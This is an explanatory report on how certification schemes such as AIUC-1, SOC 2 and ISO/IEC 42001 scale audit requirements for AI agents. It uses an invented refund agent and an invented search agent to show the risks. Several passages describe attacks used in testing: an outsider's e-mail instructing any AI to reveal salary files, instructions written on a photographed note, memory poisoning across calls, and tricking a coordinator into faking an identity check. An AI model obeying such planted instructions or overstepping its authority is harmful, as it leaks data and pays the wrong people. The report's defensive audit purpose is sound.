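# Scaling audit requirements to an AI agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment

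## What a certificate for an AI agent says, and what can be scaled

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, usually by calling other programs, known as tools. For example, software that looks up a shop's order, decides that the customer qualifies for a refund and sends the money back is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains the returns policy is not. Companies that buy agents want proof that the software will not pay the wrong person or give away a file. Some vendors now offer a certificate, a document in which an issuing body states that a named agent met a published set of requirements. A certification scheme consists of those requirements and the rules for who checks them and who issues the certificate. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created AIUC-1, a scheme for agents, in 2025.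 KPMG holds a certificate for an agent of its own and lists Fin (customer service), Harvey (legal work), Cursor (programming) and Lovable (building apps) as other holders.

Those products differ widely in what they can do and in who can access them. Anyone who runs a certification scheme therefore has to decide whether to require the same proof for every agent or more for agents that could do more damage.

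Two invented agents illustrate the choice. The *refund agent* serves the public by text and voice. It reads customer records and issues refunds of up to $200. The *search agent* answers questions from a company's staff in text, using the company's HR, legal and e-mail archives, which include mail from outsiders. It has no write tools, so it cannot send, change or delete anything, or make payments.

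### The agent and the system around it

The same model could run both agents. They would still differ in their standing instructions (the prompt), their memory, the records they can reach, their tools and permissions, and the people who approve unusual cases. The model and these other parts together make up the agentic system. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AIUC's July 2026 response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (an international body that monitors the financial system), argues for distinguishing the system from the model. It argues that an assessment of the underlying model cannot establish whether a particular deployment has appropriate controls. This is clearly true of the refund agent, because no test of the model would show whether the payment software actually rejects a $201 refund.

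A certificate therefore needs a scope, meaning the exact system, version and use that it covers. AIUC uses the related term "operating envelope" for the goals, users, data, tools, limits and approval rules within which an agent is allowed to work. The $200 cap is part of the refund agent's envelope. If the shop raises the cap to $2,000, the agent is operating outside the conditions that the assessor examined, even though the model has not changed. It also matters who sets the scope. The security specialist Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, found no definition of an agent in AIUC-1, so the vendor decides what counts as an agent and which one to submit.

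### Requirement, control and evidence

A requirement is an outcome that a scheme demands, such as the agent making no payment beyond its authority. A control is a specific safeguard that helps achieve that outcome. Evidence is whatever would persuade an outsider that the control exists and works.

AIUC's response uses a refund as its example. The risk is that an agent attempts a refund it has no authority to make, or calls the wrong payment tool. The requirement is that it uses only approved tools and stays within its limits. AIUC-1 groups the controls for this under D003: settings that authorise and check each tool call, limits on the rate or size of transactions, a log of the calls and, optionally, human approval of sensitive actions. Under D004, a tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, reach restricted data and make decisions outside its remit.

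For the $200 cap, the shop could offer a screenshot of the setting, which proves only that someone once set the cap to $200. It could produce three months of logs in which the payment software turned down larger requests. Or it could let an outsider spend some days trying to talk the agent into a larger refund, or into a long run of small ones. Logs are better proof than a screenshot, and a hostile test can reveal failures that ordinary customers never trigger. These options differ in the evidence bar they meet, meaning how much proof a scheme demands that controls work, of what kind, from whom and how recent, but the control stays the same. Adding a human approver for large refunds makes the agent safer, whereas a test does so only once someone fixes the failures it finds.

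### Who writes the rules, who checks and who relies on the result

Two older schemes come up constantly beside AIUC-1, and all three divide the work differently.

SOC 2 is a report on a company's security controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, and an independent accounting firm examines the company and signs an opinion. The signed report is the final product, so nobody issues a separate certificate. Linford & Co's *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?*, a guide from an audit firm, describes a vendor that wrote its own "SOC 2", which contained a system description, a list of controls and a statement from management that all was in order, but no auditor's opinion.

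ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI across an organisation. Certification bodies audit companies against it and issue the certificates, and accreditation bodies vet the certification bodies. BSI, a British certification company, advertises accreditation from three of these accreditation bodies for its ISO/IEC 42001 work. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), requires those who audit AI management to be competent and consistent.

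The chain is shorter in AIUC-1 because AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests on the agent and issues the certificate. Outside firms, including BSI, audit the policies, processes and operational controls of the company seeking certification. AIUC also sells insurance for agents, and Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC itself would bear the loss on a badly certified agent.

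The people who rely on a certificate are mostly buyers, such as a security team that has to approve a vendor or a bank that wants to deploy another company's agent for its customers. Accepting a certificate does not transfer their responsibility, as AIUC stresses in its response, where it also discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance. The certificate should inform the bank's judgement, but the bank remains accountable for what its agent does.

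The caller who asks the refund agent for her money back also depends on the audit, but will probably never see it. SOC 2 rules let a company share its report with customers, regulators, suppliers and directors but restrict wider use (CPA Practice Advisor, 2017). Public recognition can matter a good deal to a scheme's survival. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (RTAU, 2023), a British government unit's review of certification in older fields, notes that some sustainability schemes failed to have an impact because users did not recognise them.

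### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 attest

A SOC 2 examination can cover five subjects: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system handles data completely and correctly), confidentiality and privacy. According to Sensiba's *Key Elements of a SOC 2 Report*, a company typically has to meet the security criteria to undergo an examination. The company chooses its own controls, and the accountant judges whether they are good enough. The AICPA lists "points of focus" under its criteria, but a company's controls need not address every one. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* says that the company and the auditor determine whether the controls materially meet the criteria.

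So the shop with the refund agent could earn a clean report for encrypting its databases, promptly removing former employees' accounts and keeping its backups well rehearsed. These controls are worth having, but they don't affect what the agent does when a caller says her brother's refund should go to her own card.

The AICPA has begun to address such questions. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that a draft revision adds points of focus on prompt manipulation, data poisoning (the corruption of data on which a model depends), model monitoring and the risks of automated decisions. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If approved, the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, with early adoption allowed. The draft narrows the gap but probably does not close it. If the present rule on points of focus survives,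 a company could still meet a criterion without addressing every point. An auditor can also confirm that a company has a procedure against prompt manipulation without trying to manipulate the agent.

ISO/IEC 42001 is even further removed from the individual agent. ISO describes it as a set of requirements for establishing, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system, which in practice means policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* gives a sample scope statement for a fictional company, ABC Corp, whose product is the "Debra AI Agent". The certificate would cover the management system that governs ABC Corp's role as a provider of AI services through Debra, but a buyer who sees the agent's name on it could mistake it for an assessment of Debra itself. Auditors may well test systems, as well as conduct interviews and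 review documents, but they do so to judge how the company manages its AI work.

Suppose an outsider sends the company an e-mail with a line telling any AI that reads it to quote from the salary files in its next answer. This is an attempt at prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in content it should treat only as data. A SOC 2 report may establish who has access to the mail archive, and an ISO/IEC 42001 audit may establish that the company listed prompt injection as a risk and assigned someone to deal with it. But someone has to test the search agent with such an e-mail to learn whether it follows the instruction.

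AIUC-1 aims to fill that gap. According to Sensiba, an AIUC-1 auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs, and the agent must face thousands of adversarial prompts before it is certified. Sensiba announced its own accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor in the same text. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) similarly places ISO/IEC 42001 at the level of the organisation and AIUC-1 at the level of a specific deployment. Schellman audits against AIUC-1 and has an obvious reason to recommend both, though Zeltser distinguishes them in much the same way.

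Some vendors are assessed under more than one scheme. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI software for auditors, already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report when it added AIUC-1. The scheme owners have noticed the demand. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported in October that the AICPA and AIUC had partnered on a certification for AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as SOC 2 and AIUC-1 combined.

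### Three things a scheme can scale

The people who design a scheme can make it heavier or lighter in three places.

Audit standards can vary which requirements apply. SOC 2 does this in a rough way by letting a report cover one or more of the five subjects, but the company chooses them based more on its own wishes and its customers' demands than on any measure of risk. AIUC-1 applies some requirements only to agents with certain capabilities. Of the two example agents, only the refund agent would be subject to rules about spoken input and payment limits.

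They can also keep the list the same and vary the strength of the evidence, as SOC 2 does. For a Type 1 report, the auditor considers whether the controls are suitably designed, and for a Type 2 report, also whether they operated effectively. A company can therefore move from Type 1 to Type 2 without adding controls, by providing evidence that its existing ones worked.

The last variable is how often the evidence must be renewed. AIUC-1 combines an annual audit with quarterly technical tests. RTAU's review of older fields found that cybersecurity certification must be detailed to be effective, but that a more detailed certificate may have a shorter useful life. This is a problem for agents, because their certificates are useful only if they are detailed. Renewal can also be triggered by a material change, meaning one large enough to require fresh assessment. AIUC's candidates include a new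 model version, a new tool, a higher transaction limit, added memory and a different customer population. AIUC prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one wherever the company can demonstrate which parts the change did not affect.

These choices are independent. A scheme could apply the same requirements to both example agents but accept documents as evidence for one and require adversarial testing of the other. It could also run the same tests on both, monthly for the refund agent and yearly for the search agent. An objection to shortening the list of requirements for supposedly harmless agents may therefore not apply to testing dangerous agents more often. Different controls can also meet the same requirement. Under the SOC 2 guidance that Baker Tilly summarises, a smaller, less complex organisation may meet the same governance objectives with a simpler structure.

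The main alternatives are *proportionate controls*, where requirements or evidence increase with an agent's assessed risk, and *uniform controls*, where the requirements and the evidence needed are the same for every agent in the scheme. Uniform controls make certificates easy to compare, while proportionate controls direct more effort to riskier agents, provided that the risk has been assessed correctly.

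That proviso already matters for the two example agents. A uniform scheme would put both through a test of payment limits, which is irrelevant to the search agent. A proportionate scheme would first have to rank them. The refund agent talks to anyone who calls, and its $200 cap applies to each refund, not to the total, so 500 wrongful refunds would cost $100,000. The search agent moves no money, and only staff can query it. But it reads personnel files and legal advice, and anyone who knows a company email address can send text that it may read.

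## Drawing the boundary: memory, sub-agents and shared platforms

An audit starts by fixing a boundary, which means listing the parts of the system that the auditor will and will not examine. Nobody can rank the search agent's risk until that boundary is agreed. Its vendor might submit the model, the prompt and the search function, but leave out the mail archive as the customer's responsibility. The auditor would then have no reason to plant a hostile e-mail in the archive, and the agent could be certified without being tested against the attack most likely to work on it.

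### What belongs inside

AIUC's *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board lists the parts of an agentic system that an assessment may need to include. The table below applies that list to the two example agents.

| Part of the system | What a certificate can miss if the boundary leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Model and version | The vendor moves to a newer model that follows planted instructions more often. |
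| Prompts, policies and guardrails | Someone deletes the line telling the refund agent to pay only the person who placed the order. |
| Retrieval sources | An outsider's e-mail carries instructions into the search agent's answers. |
| Memory and stored state | A false claim made in one call affects the refund agent's decisions in later calls. |
| Tools and connected systems | The payment software accepts a second refund on the same order. |
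| Identities and permissions | The search agent logs in as an administrator and shows salary files to a junior employee. |
| Sub-agents | A helper agent issues refunds under a separate, higher limit. |
| Human approval and escalation | The approver receives 300 requests a day and accepts them all. |
| Limits on money, time, rate and volume | One caller collects fifty refunds of $199. |
| Monitoring and recovery | Nobody spots the fifty refunds until the end of the month. |
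| Production environment and outside suppliers | Engineers have switched off an input filter in the live system that was on in the test copy. |

Identities are easy to overlook because they can cause harm even when every part of the agent works correctly. Suppose the search agent uses its own account, which can open everything, instead of the account of the employee who asks. The employee can then read a colleague's disciplinary record, even though the model answers accurately and the search tool works correctly. A tester who logs in as an administrator won't notice the problem. AIUC-1 requires limits on data access according to the task, the user's role, the agent's role and the context (A003), and an auditor can check this only if the accounts are inside the boundary.

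Auditors usually cannot inspect the model itself, because most vendors rent it from another company that won't give a customer's auditor access. AIUC-1 relies on documents instead. It requires vendors to investigate their model suppliers (E006), and for misuse in cyber attacks or mass-casualty weapons it uses the model developer's own test results (F001 and F002). This seems reasonable, since a vendor is unlikely to test a model's knowledge of nerve agents better than its developer. But buyers should be able to see which part of the certificate depends on the supplier's own claims.

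A wide boundary also burdens the vendor, because a change to any part inside it may require reassessment. A vendor that rewrites its prompts every week would prefer to keep them out of scope, but an old certificate is most misleading about the parts that change most often.

### Who draws it

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser objects that the vendor currently chooses which agent to submit and which tools, data flows and deployment context to include. The shop could submit its refund agent with text chat only, then run the same agent on the telephone, where callers can play recordings or impersonate a relative. It could also submit a version that only looks up orders and add the payment tool later. Neither certificate would contain a false statement, but a buyer who saw only the badge would overestimate what each one covered.

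AIUC has since said more about scope in its July 2026 submission, which describes scoping by an agent's capabilities, architecture and deployment context, and links this method to which requirements apply. This answers part of the objection, because a vendor that puts forward an agent that makes payments should not be able to drop the payment rules as inconvenient.

The requirements and controls that AIUC released on 15 July still don't define an agent, although AIUC proposed a definition for the Financial Stability Board's glossary. They also don't require a vendor with several agents to submit the riskiest. Schellman writes that companies with several agents typically start with the highest-risk ones, but a vendor could do the opposite. In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, an article from ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate, Limebear writes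 that the vendor signs its certification contract during the same stage that settles the scope. This gives some reason for caution, because an assessor who insists on a wider boundary at that stage may be disagreeing with a customer who has not yet signed.

A scheme could remove most of this discretion with two rules. The first would extend the boundary to every tool and data source the live agent can reach, unless the vendor gives a reason for leaving one out. The second would require the certificate to list any exclusions. The second rule takes little effort and probably does more good, because buyers can judge an exclusion only if they know about it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that even a technically rigorous evaluation can offer little insight if its results are reported selectively or obscurely.

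Zeltser advises buyers to find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and warns that a scope as vague as "the agent" usually means the certificate won't cover what the buyer uses. AIUC suggests that a bank's assurance record state the configuration and operating envelope, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of testing, any open findings, and the events that trigger reassessment. For the refund agent, a scope statement that a buyer could compare with the product in an afternoon might name the software release and model version. It might also say that the assessment covered text and voice, read access to customer records, and refunds of up to $200 each, but not the fraud team's manual review of large refunds.

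### Memory that outlasts a conversation

Architectural features such as persistent memory make the boundary harder to draw. Many tests treat each conversation as a fresh start, but if an agent stores notes between conversations, an attacker can split an attack across them, and each conversation might pass a test on its own. For example, a caller tells the refund agent on Monday that a manager has exempted her from returning goods. The agent declines to pay but saves the remark to her file. When she asks for a refund on Thursday, the agent finds in its notes that she is exempt.

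To catch this, a tester has to plant a false statement, end the session, and see what the agent does with the statement in a later session. The tester should also come back as a different customer to check that one person's notes do not affect another's case. Finally, the tester should ask for the note to be deleted and check that it is gone.

Memory also makes test results less representative of the system in use. An assessor who tests the refund agent with an empty memory sees only how it behaves on its first day. After six months of calls, the agent may behave differently even if the model and prompt are unchanged, because its notes have become part of its input. One remedy is to test a copy loaded with realistic notes. A cheaper one is to limit what the agent may store, for instance to order numbers and delivery preferences, so that an attacker has less memory to poison.

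AIUC recommends that agentic systems in finance prevent or detect manipulation through memory. The July release of its own standard has controls on how long a vendor keeps customers' data (A001), on persistent access to data beyond the task (A003) and on keeping passwords and keys out of stored conversation history (A008), but none specifically on what an agent stores for its own later use. An auditor could still examine this through the general adversarial tests, but two auditors would probably not examine it equally thoroughly.

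### Work handed to sub-agents

Suppose the shop rebuilds its refund agent as a coordinator with two sub-agents, one to check the caller's identity and one to issue the payment. The payment agent has no contact with the caller and pays when the coordinator sends a message that the check succeeded. If an attacker can trick the coordinator into sending that message when the check has not succeeded, the identity check provides no protection, however well it performs when tested alone.

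A sub-agent may receive all the coordinator's permissions because that was the easiest way to build it, so a helper meant to read order numbers can also issue refunds. If the $200 cap applies to each agent and the coordinator can start five payment agents, they could pay out $1,000 on one order. An auditor therefore has to ask whether a limit applies to the agent, the order, the customer or the whole system.

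The number of possible hand-off routes grows faster than the number of agents. If any agent can pass work to any other, three agents have six routes and ten agents have 90. Testing all 90 thoroughly is impractical, so a sensible designer forbids most of them and asks the auditor to confirm that the forbidden routes are blocked.

AIUC-1 is fairly lenient here. It divides its controls into "shoulds" and "mays", and the supplementary "mays" are optional for vendors. Authentication between agents is listed as an example under a "should" (B008), but the examples under "mays" include stopping a sub-agent from silently inheriting a parent's elevated permissions (A003) and logging what a coordinator delegates and the outcome (E015). In the same submission, AIUC recommends that financial institutions prevent or detect unsafe delegation and test interactions between agents, so it recommends several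 things that its own certificate leaves optional.

AIUC-1's broad requirement that an agent stay within its authorised privileges (B006) still applies, so a sub-agent caught issuing forbidden refunds should fail. The optional log matters most when something goes wrong in use. Without a record of who delegated what, an investigator can see that the payment agent paid $1,000, but not whether the coordinator was deceived, the identity check failed or someone set the cap wrongly.

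### Many customers on one platform

Many vendors run a single installation for hundreds of client companies, an arrangement known as multi-tenancy. This adds the risk that one client's data will appear in another client's answers. The data could leak through a shared search index, a cache of recent answers, a common memory store or a model that the vendor trained on all its clients' conversations.

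AIUC-1 treats separation between customers as a "should" (A005). Its examples include logical and physical separation of data, separate encryption for each customer and barriers between customers' data during training. The standard also calls for consent and disclosure where a vendor combines customers' data. An auditor can check much of this by reading configuration files, but a direct test is more convincing. The tester opens two accounts, gives the first an invented fact (say, a supplier called Marrowby Glass) and then tries by every available means to get the second account's agent to mention it. Because the name exists nowhere else, a single mention proves that data leaked between the accounts.

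Finding no leak proves less than finding one, since a leak might appear only under heavy traffic or after an unusual query. A test of one client's agent, however thorough, can't show that clients' data is kept separate if the other clients' data is outside the audit's scope.

### The Cloud Security Alliance draft

The fullest attempt to build these differences into a scheme is a March 2026 draft by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that runs assurance programmes for cloud and AI services. The draft distinguishes between copilots, autonomous agents, orchestrators and multi-tenant services. It requires at least 50 adversarial test cases for an autonomous agent, estimates the auditor time involved and proposes continuous certification.

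The typology is useful because the four types can fail in different ways and so need different proof. A person decides whether to act on a copilot's suggestions, so the vendor's case depends on that person. An auditor would want to see that the copilot cannot act alone, and that users reject bad suggestions often enough for their approval to be an effective safeguard. An autonomous agent has no such person at each step, so the proof depends more on its permissions, its limits and attempts to break them. For an orchestrator, which directs other agents, the proof has to cover the hand-offs, including what each sub-agent may do and who can stop the whole group. The vendor of a multi-tenant service has to show separation between customers.

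These types overlap. The rebuilt refund agent acts without approval, directs two sub-agents and might run on a platform shared with other shops, so it could belong to three types at once. A vendor allowed to choose one label would have an incentive to pick the one that requires the least work, so it is safer to require the proof for every type that fits. The label "copilot" deserves particular suspicion because users may keep clicking the approve button after they have stopped reading what they approve.

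Suppose a tester makes 50 independent attacks on an agent and all of them fail. If the true success rate of such attacks is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^50, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 5.8%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect result is therefore still compatible with about one attack in 17 succeeding. If one attack in 100 succeeds, the agent would pass all 50 tests about 60% of the time, but a fraudster who called such a refund agent 500 times would almost certainly get through at least once.

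The figures get worse if the tester spreads the 50 cases over several kinds of attack. With five kinds and ten cases each, ten failed attacks of one kind rule out only success rates above about 26% for that kind. Fifty rewordings of the same trick would also be worth much less than 50 different tricks. Limebear reports that ElevenLabs' agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. If all the attacks in 417 independent tests failed, the upper limit would be near 0.7%. The CSA's minimum therefore excludes vendors who have hardly tested at all, but meeting it should not reassure anyone about an agent that strangers can attack repeatedly.

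The estimates of auditor time give buyers a rough idea of how long an audit should take, so they can be suspicious of one that took a fraction of that time.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) does not appear to have adopted the draft. Its current programme page, *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*, lists two levels, which differ in who does the checking. At Level 1 a company assesses itself, with an optional automated check of its answers. At Level 2 an independent assessor extends an existing ISO certification or SOC 2 report to AI. The page has no separate tier for agents and does not mention the four system types. The CSA did announce an extension, a Catastrophic Risk Annex, which addresses loss of human oversight and uncontrolled system behaviour, with a rollout in four phases from June 2026.

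For agents in general, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) turned to another organisation's scheme, announcing on 30 June 2026 that it was adding AIUC-1 certification to its STAR Registry, a public list of providers and their assessments. Listed organisations that hold an AIUC-1 certificate can now add a trustmark to their entry (Lagonsin, 2026). This will help buyers find certified vendors, but it also brings back the scope problem in a small way, because the entry belongs to an organisation while the certificate applies to particular agents. A company that had certified one of its seven agents could display the same mark as a company that had certified all seven, so buyers still have to read the certificate's scope.

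### Controls inherited from a platform

Many companies build their agents on a certified platform. Examining the platform's encryption and customer separation again for each company would be wasteful. A scheme can let these companies rely on inherited controls, meaning controls already certified on the platform, so that the audit covers only what they have added or changed.

ElevenLabs sells its platform partly on this basis. Limebear writes that companies building on it start with "up to 75%" of AIUC-1's requirements already met and typically reach full certification in four weeks, compared with the usual four to eight. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, certified a voice agent that answers enquiries around the clock in four weeks, and its engineers spent less than two hours configuring the tests.

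These figures come from a seller, and "up to" could mean a much lower share. They are still plausible, because a platform can encrypt calls, separate customers, keep logs and tell callers at the start that they are talking to an AI, all for every client at once. The two hours cover only setting up tests, not any time that lawyers and managers may have spent on policies. A property-enquiry agent may also be a favourable case, since an agent that moves money would need more work on tools and limits.

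Taken at face value, the 75% figure leaves about 13 of AIUC-1's 51 requirements to the customer. Limebear does not list them, but the wording of the standard suggests which they are. A company has to define the risks of its own deployment (C001), decide which topics are out of bounds (C004), name the people responsible when the agent fails (E001 to E003), identify the laws that apply to it (E012) and restrict its own tools (D003). For a shop building the refund agent on a certified voice platform, the customer's share includes the $200 cap and the rule about whose card gets the money, so it may carry more than a quarter of the risk.

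Responsibility rarely divides cleanly between platform and customer, because many controls depend on both. The platform may provide an input filter that the shop can turn down because it annoys genuine callers, or a log that the shop can set to delete after a day. The platform's auditor has confirmed that these controls can work, but someone still has to check whether they do under the shop's settings. That person should also run at least some hostile tests on the finished agent, since a careless prompt on a certified platform can produce an agent that nobody has tested.

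The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) place this duty on the customer, which they define as the party responsible for designing, implementing and enforcing controls on AI risk within its own organisation. AIUC holds that neither a provider's certificate nor a test of the model is enough to show that a particular deployment is under control.

Inheritance works only if somebody writes down which side is responsible for what. AIUC-1 includes a document that does this for the security duties of the platform and the company deploying it, but makes it optional (a "may" in E017). This looks like a mistake for any agent that claims inherited controls. If the platform's staff think the shop monitors for suspicious refunds, and the shop thinks the platform does, each can pass its own audit while nobody monitors the refunds.

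Inheriting controls also spreads audit errors. If an auditor wrongly passes the platform's customer separation, the error carries over to every agent built on the platform, and hundreds of certificates can be wrong at once. AIUC suggests that institutions and authorities track how many firms or business lines depend on a common model or agent platform, and warns that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". It would make sense to examine a shared control more strictly as more agents rely on it. The added cost per customer would be small.

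## AIUC-1: requirements switched on by what an agent can do

Once the vendor and the assessor have agreed on a boundary, they have to decide which requirements apply to the agent inside it. Under AIUC-1, this depends mainly on what the agent can do. Each requirement has a label listing the capabilities that make it apply.

### Domains, requirements and controls

AIUC's July 2026 release has 51 requirements in six domains, with 130 controls beneath them. Limebear counts 65 of the controls as mandatory and 65 as optional.

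The first letter of a requirement's code gives its domain. The A requirements, on data and privacy, cover what the agent may read, what it must not reveal and how the vendor uses customers' data. B, security, includes attacks on the agent and actions it has no authority to take. C, safety, covers harmful or off-topic answers and when a person should step in. The four D requirements, on reliability, cover invented answers and unsafe tool calls, with a safeguard and an outside test for each. E, accountability, covers plans for when the agent fails, checks on suppliers, logs and a duty to tell users they are dealing with AI. The two F requirements cover cyber attacks and mass-casualty weapons. Safety and accountability, the two largest domains, contain 27 of the 51 requirements.

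AIUC-1 also started with 51 requirements, but some of them were different. Aguardic, a software vendor, reports that AIUC merged two of the originals into others in early 2026. LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* accordingly lists 49 for the January version, though it calls them "controls", so they could be confused with the 130 controls. Two additions for coding agents, A008 and B010, brought the total back to 51. The early-2026 revision also changed 26 requirements, about half of the standard, according to the wiki entry *AIUC-1*. The next revision focused on agents' permissions, outside suppliers and the security of MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools). AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so two agents certified at different times may have met rather different requirements.

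A typical requirement is A006, which requires safeguards against leaking personal data through an agent's output. *Prevent PII (personally identifiable information) leakage*, myctrl.tools' unofficial copy of the text from April 2026, lists three controls. Two are "core" controls (the "shoulds"). One filters personal details out of answers and logs, and the other restricts which staff can open systems that hold such details, for example by role or through an approval step. The third control is "supplemental" (a "may") and connects the agent to any software the company already uses to stop confidential data from leaving.

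The typical evidence for all three is a screenshot of code or settings. The refund agent's vendor might show the code that deletes card numbers before a conversation goes into the log, and the list of employees who may read that log.

Whole requirements can be optional too. Aguardic found that the early-2026 version had both mandatory and optional security requirements, while all seven data and privacy requirements were mandatory. No agent therefore has to meet all 51 requirements, even before taking its capabilities into account.

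### From questionnaire to checklist

AIUC added a scoping questionnaire about capabilities in the same early-2026 revision. The vendor completes it during the first stage of certification, when the assessor reviews what the agent does and the company's existing policies, technical documents and safeguards. The answers produce a list of the agent's capabilities, which for the search agent would include text generation and perhaps nothing else.

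The assessor can then compare each label in the standard with the agent's capabilities. A requirement and its core controls go on the checklist if the requirement's label matches one of those capabilities or if it applies to every agent. The vendor fixes any gaps before the tests and the audit begin.

AIUC usually estimates that the whole process takes four to eight weeks. *AIUC-1 Certification*, a glossary entry by certificate holder Fin, notes that AIUC gives a longer estimate of five to ten weeks elsewhere. AIUC attributes the variation to the maturity of a company's safeguards and governance, so a simple agent at a disorganised company could take longer to certify than a complicated agent at a well-run one.

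A006 is labelled "Universal", meaning that it applies to every agent. myctrl.tools' *Prevent output vulnerabilities* lists the same label for C006, which requires vendors to keep harmful code and unsafe links in an answer from reaching the user. D002, which requires an outside expert to test how often the agent invents things, is labelled "Text-generation, Voice-generation" in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*. Either capability presumably triggers the requirement, since an agent that writes but never speaks can still invent a returns policy. D004, on outside tests of tool calls, is labelled "Automation" in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*. Limebear also mentions requirements for agents that generate code.

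Under this method, adding a capability to an agent can add requirements but never remove them. A vendor that adds voice to a text agent must still meet the text requirements. If the vendor removes the agent's payment tool, it can drop the requirements that came with that tool, which gives vendors a mild incentive to remove tools they do not need.

The labels are also all-or-nothing. An agent that can issue a $5 voucher and one that can wire $5 million both count as automation, so both face the same requirements. Their audits can differ only in how thoroughly the testers probe each agent and how strictly the auditor judges its limits.

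Of these four requirements, the two that depend on capability both need a report from an outside tester, while A006 and C006 can be met with evidence of code and settings. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern across the standard, but they suggest that a new capability can increase both the number of requirements and the strength of the evidence needed.

The choice of labels leaves two gaps. The first is that the labels describe what an agent produces or does, but not what it takes in. Suppose the shop lets customers upload photographs of damaged goods. A fraudster could write an instruction to the agent on a piece of paper and photograph it beside a broken vase. The uploads create a new route for prompt injection, but the agent generates nothing new, so none of these labels would change. The general requirements on adversarial testing would still apply, and a careful tester would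 try such a photograph, but would have to think of it without help from the labels.

The other gap concerns agents that use tools only to read. If "Automation" means changing something in another system, the search agent falls outside D004, even though D004 tests access to restricted information, among other things. If it means any tool call, nearly every agent qualifies and the label does little to distinguish between them. AIUC could fix this by stating in the label whether reading counts.

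### Audience and sensitive data

None of these labels refers to who uses the agent or how sensitive its data is. Fin's entry treats both internal automation and customer service as candidates for certification. A006 has the same wording for an agent that sees order numbers and one that reads disciplinary files. The labels alone would therefore give the search agent a shorter list of requirements than the refund agent, even though the search agent handles much more sensitive material.

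An agent's audience and data matter in other ways. Sensitive data is one reason companies submit an agent early, according to an article published by the Cloud Security Alliance, though the scheme does not require them to.

Audience and data also influence the tests. D002 and D004 both call for a testing scope based on a risk taxonomy, the company's own list of what could go wrong with its agent, so the result depends heavily on what the company writes in that list. If the search agent's vendor lists the exposure of salaries to junior staff, the testers have a reason to spend days trying to cause it. They may still think of it if the vendor leaves it out, but they won't find it in the capability labels.

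AIUC's own submission to the Financial Stability Board recommends assurance in proportion to risk and treats the sensitivity of data and an agent's external reach as indicators of exposure. An assessor who follows that advice would probably test the search agent much harder than its label suggests. Two assessors could easily disagree about how much harder, though, because the labels contain no criteria they could apply consistently.

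### What coding agents added

AIUC extended the standard to coding agents with help from the app builder Lovable. Together they identified 75 risks. This work led to two requirements, A008 on leaked credentials and B010 on the security of the code an agent generates.

To see why B010 is needed, suppose a florist asks a coding agent for a website where customers can check their orders. The agent builds a site where each order's web address ends in the order number. The florist successfully looks up a test order and publishes the site. Anyone who changes the number can read a stranger's name, home address and the message on the card. The agent did what the florist asked, and the florist, who cannot read code, had no way to notice the fault.

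A text-only agent could give the florist bad advice about web security, but someone would have to act on it before it caused harm, and a programmer might object first. A coding agent's mistake goes live with the site and harms the florist's customers, who have never dealt with the agent. If the agent usually builds order pages this way, it may repeat the fault on every site it makes.

C006 concerns vulnerabilities in output, but it does not cover this problem well. Its examples include stripping or encoding malicious content, blocking unsafe addresses and checking that structured output has the expected form. These measures protect people who read answers on a screen. A coding agent can't strip the code out of its answer, because the code is the product, and the florist's order page contains nothing malicious to detect. The vendor needs different safeguards, such as scanning the generated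 program for known weaknesses or testing whether one user can open another's records.

A008 deals with passwords and keys. A coding agent often handles these because the app it is building has to connect to a database or a payment service, while an agent that answers questions about opening hours has none to leak. The coding agent might put the payment service's key in the part of the website that every visitor's browser downloads, where anyone can find it, or leave it in a saved conversation that a colleague later opens.

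The case for tying A008 to coding is weaker than it is for B010, because an agent that produces only text can still see secrets. Employees e-mail each other passwords even when policy forbids it, and the search agent reads those e-mails. One well-phrased question might retrieve the login for the company's bank account. For credentials, it would make more sense to ask whether an agent can reach secrets than whether it writes code.

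The 75 risks produced only two new requirements, probably because existing requirements already covered most of them. For example, a coding agent might follow a hostile instruction hidden in the documentation of software it is using, but that is prompt injection, which the security domain addresses for agents in general. It might also delete a live database, which existing requirements cover as an unauthorised action. A long list of risks is still useful, because testers can use it to decide what to try under the existing requirements.

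Lovable helped write rules for a certificate it holds, and ElevenLabs, another holder, is a technical contributor on voice. Companies that build these products know how the products fail, and a standard written without them would probably miss some of those failures. But they have an interest in requirements their own products can meet, so AIUC also needs contributors who attack coding and voice agents.

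### The refund agent, one capability at a time

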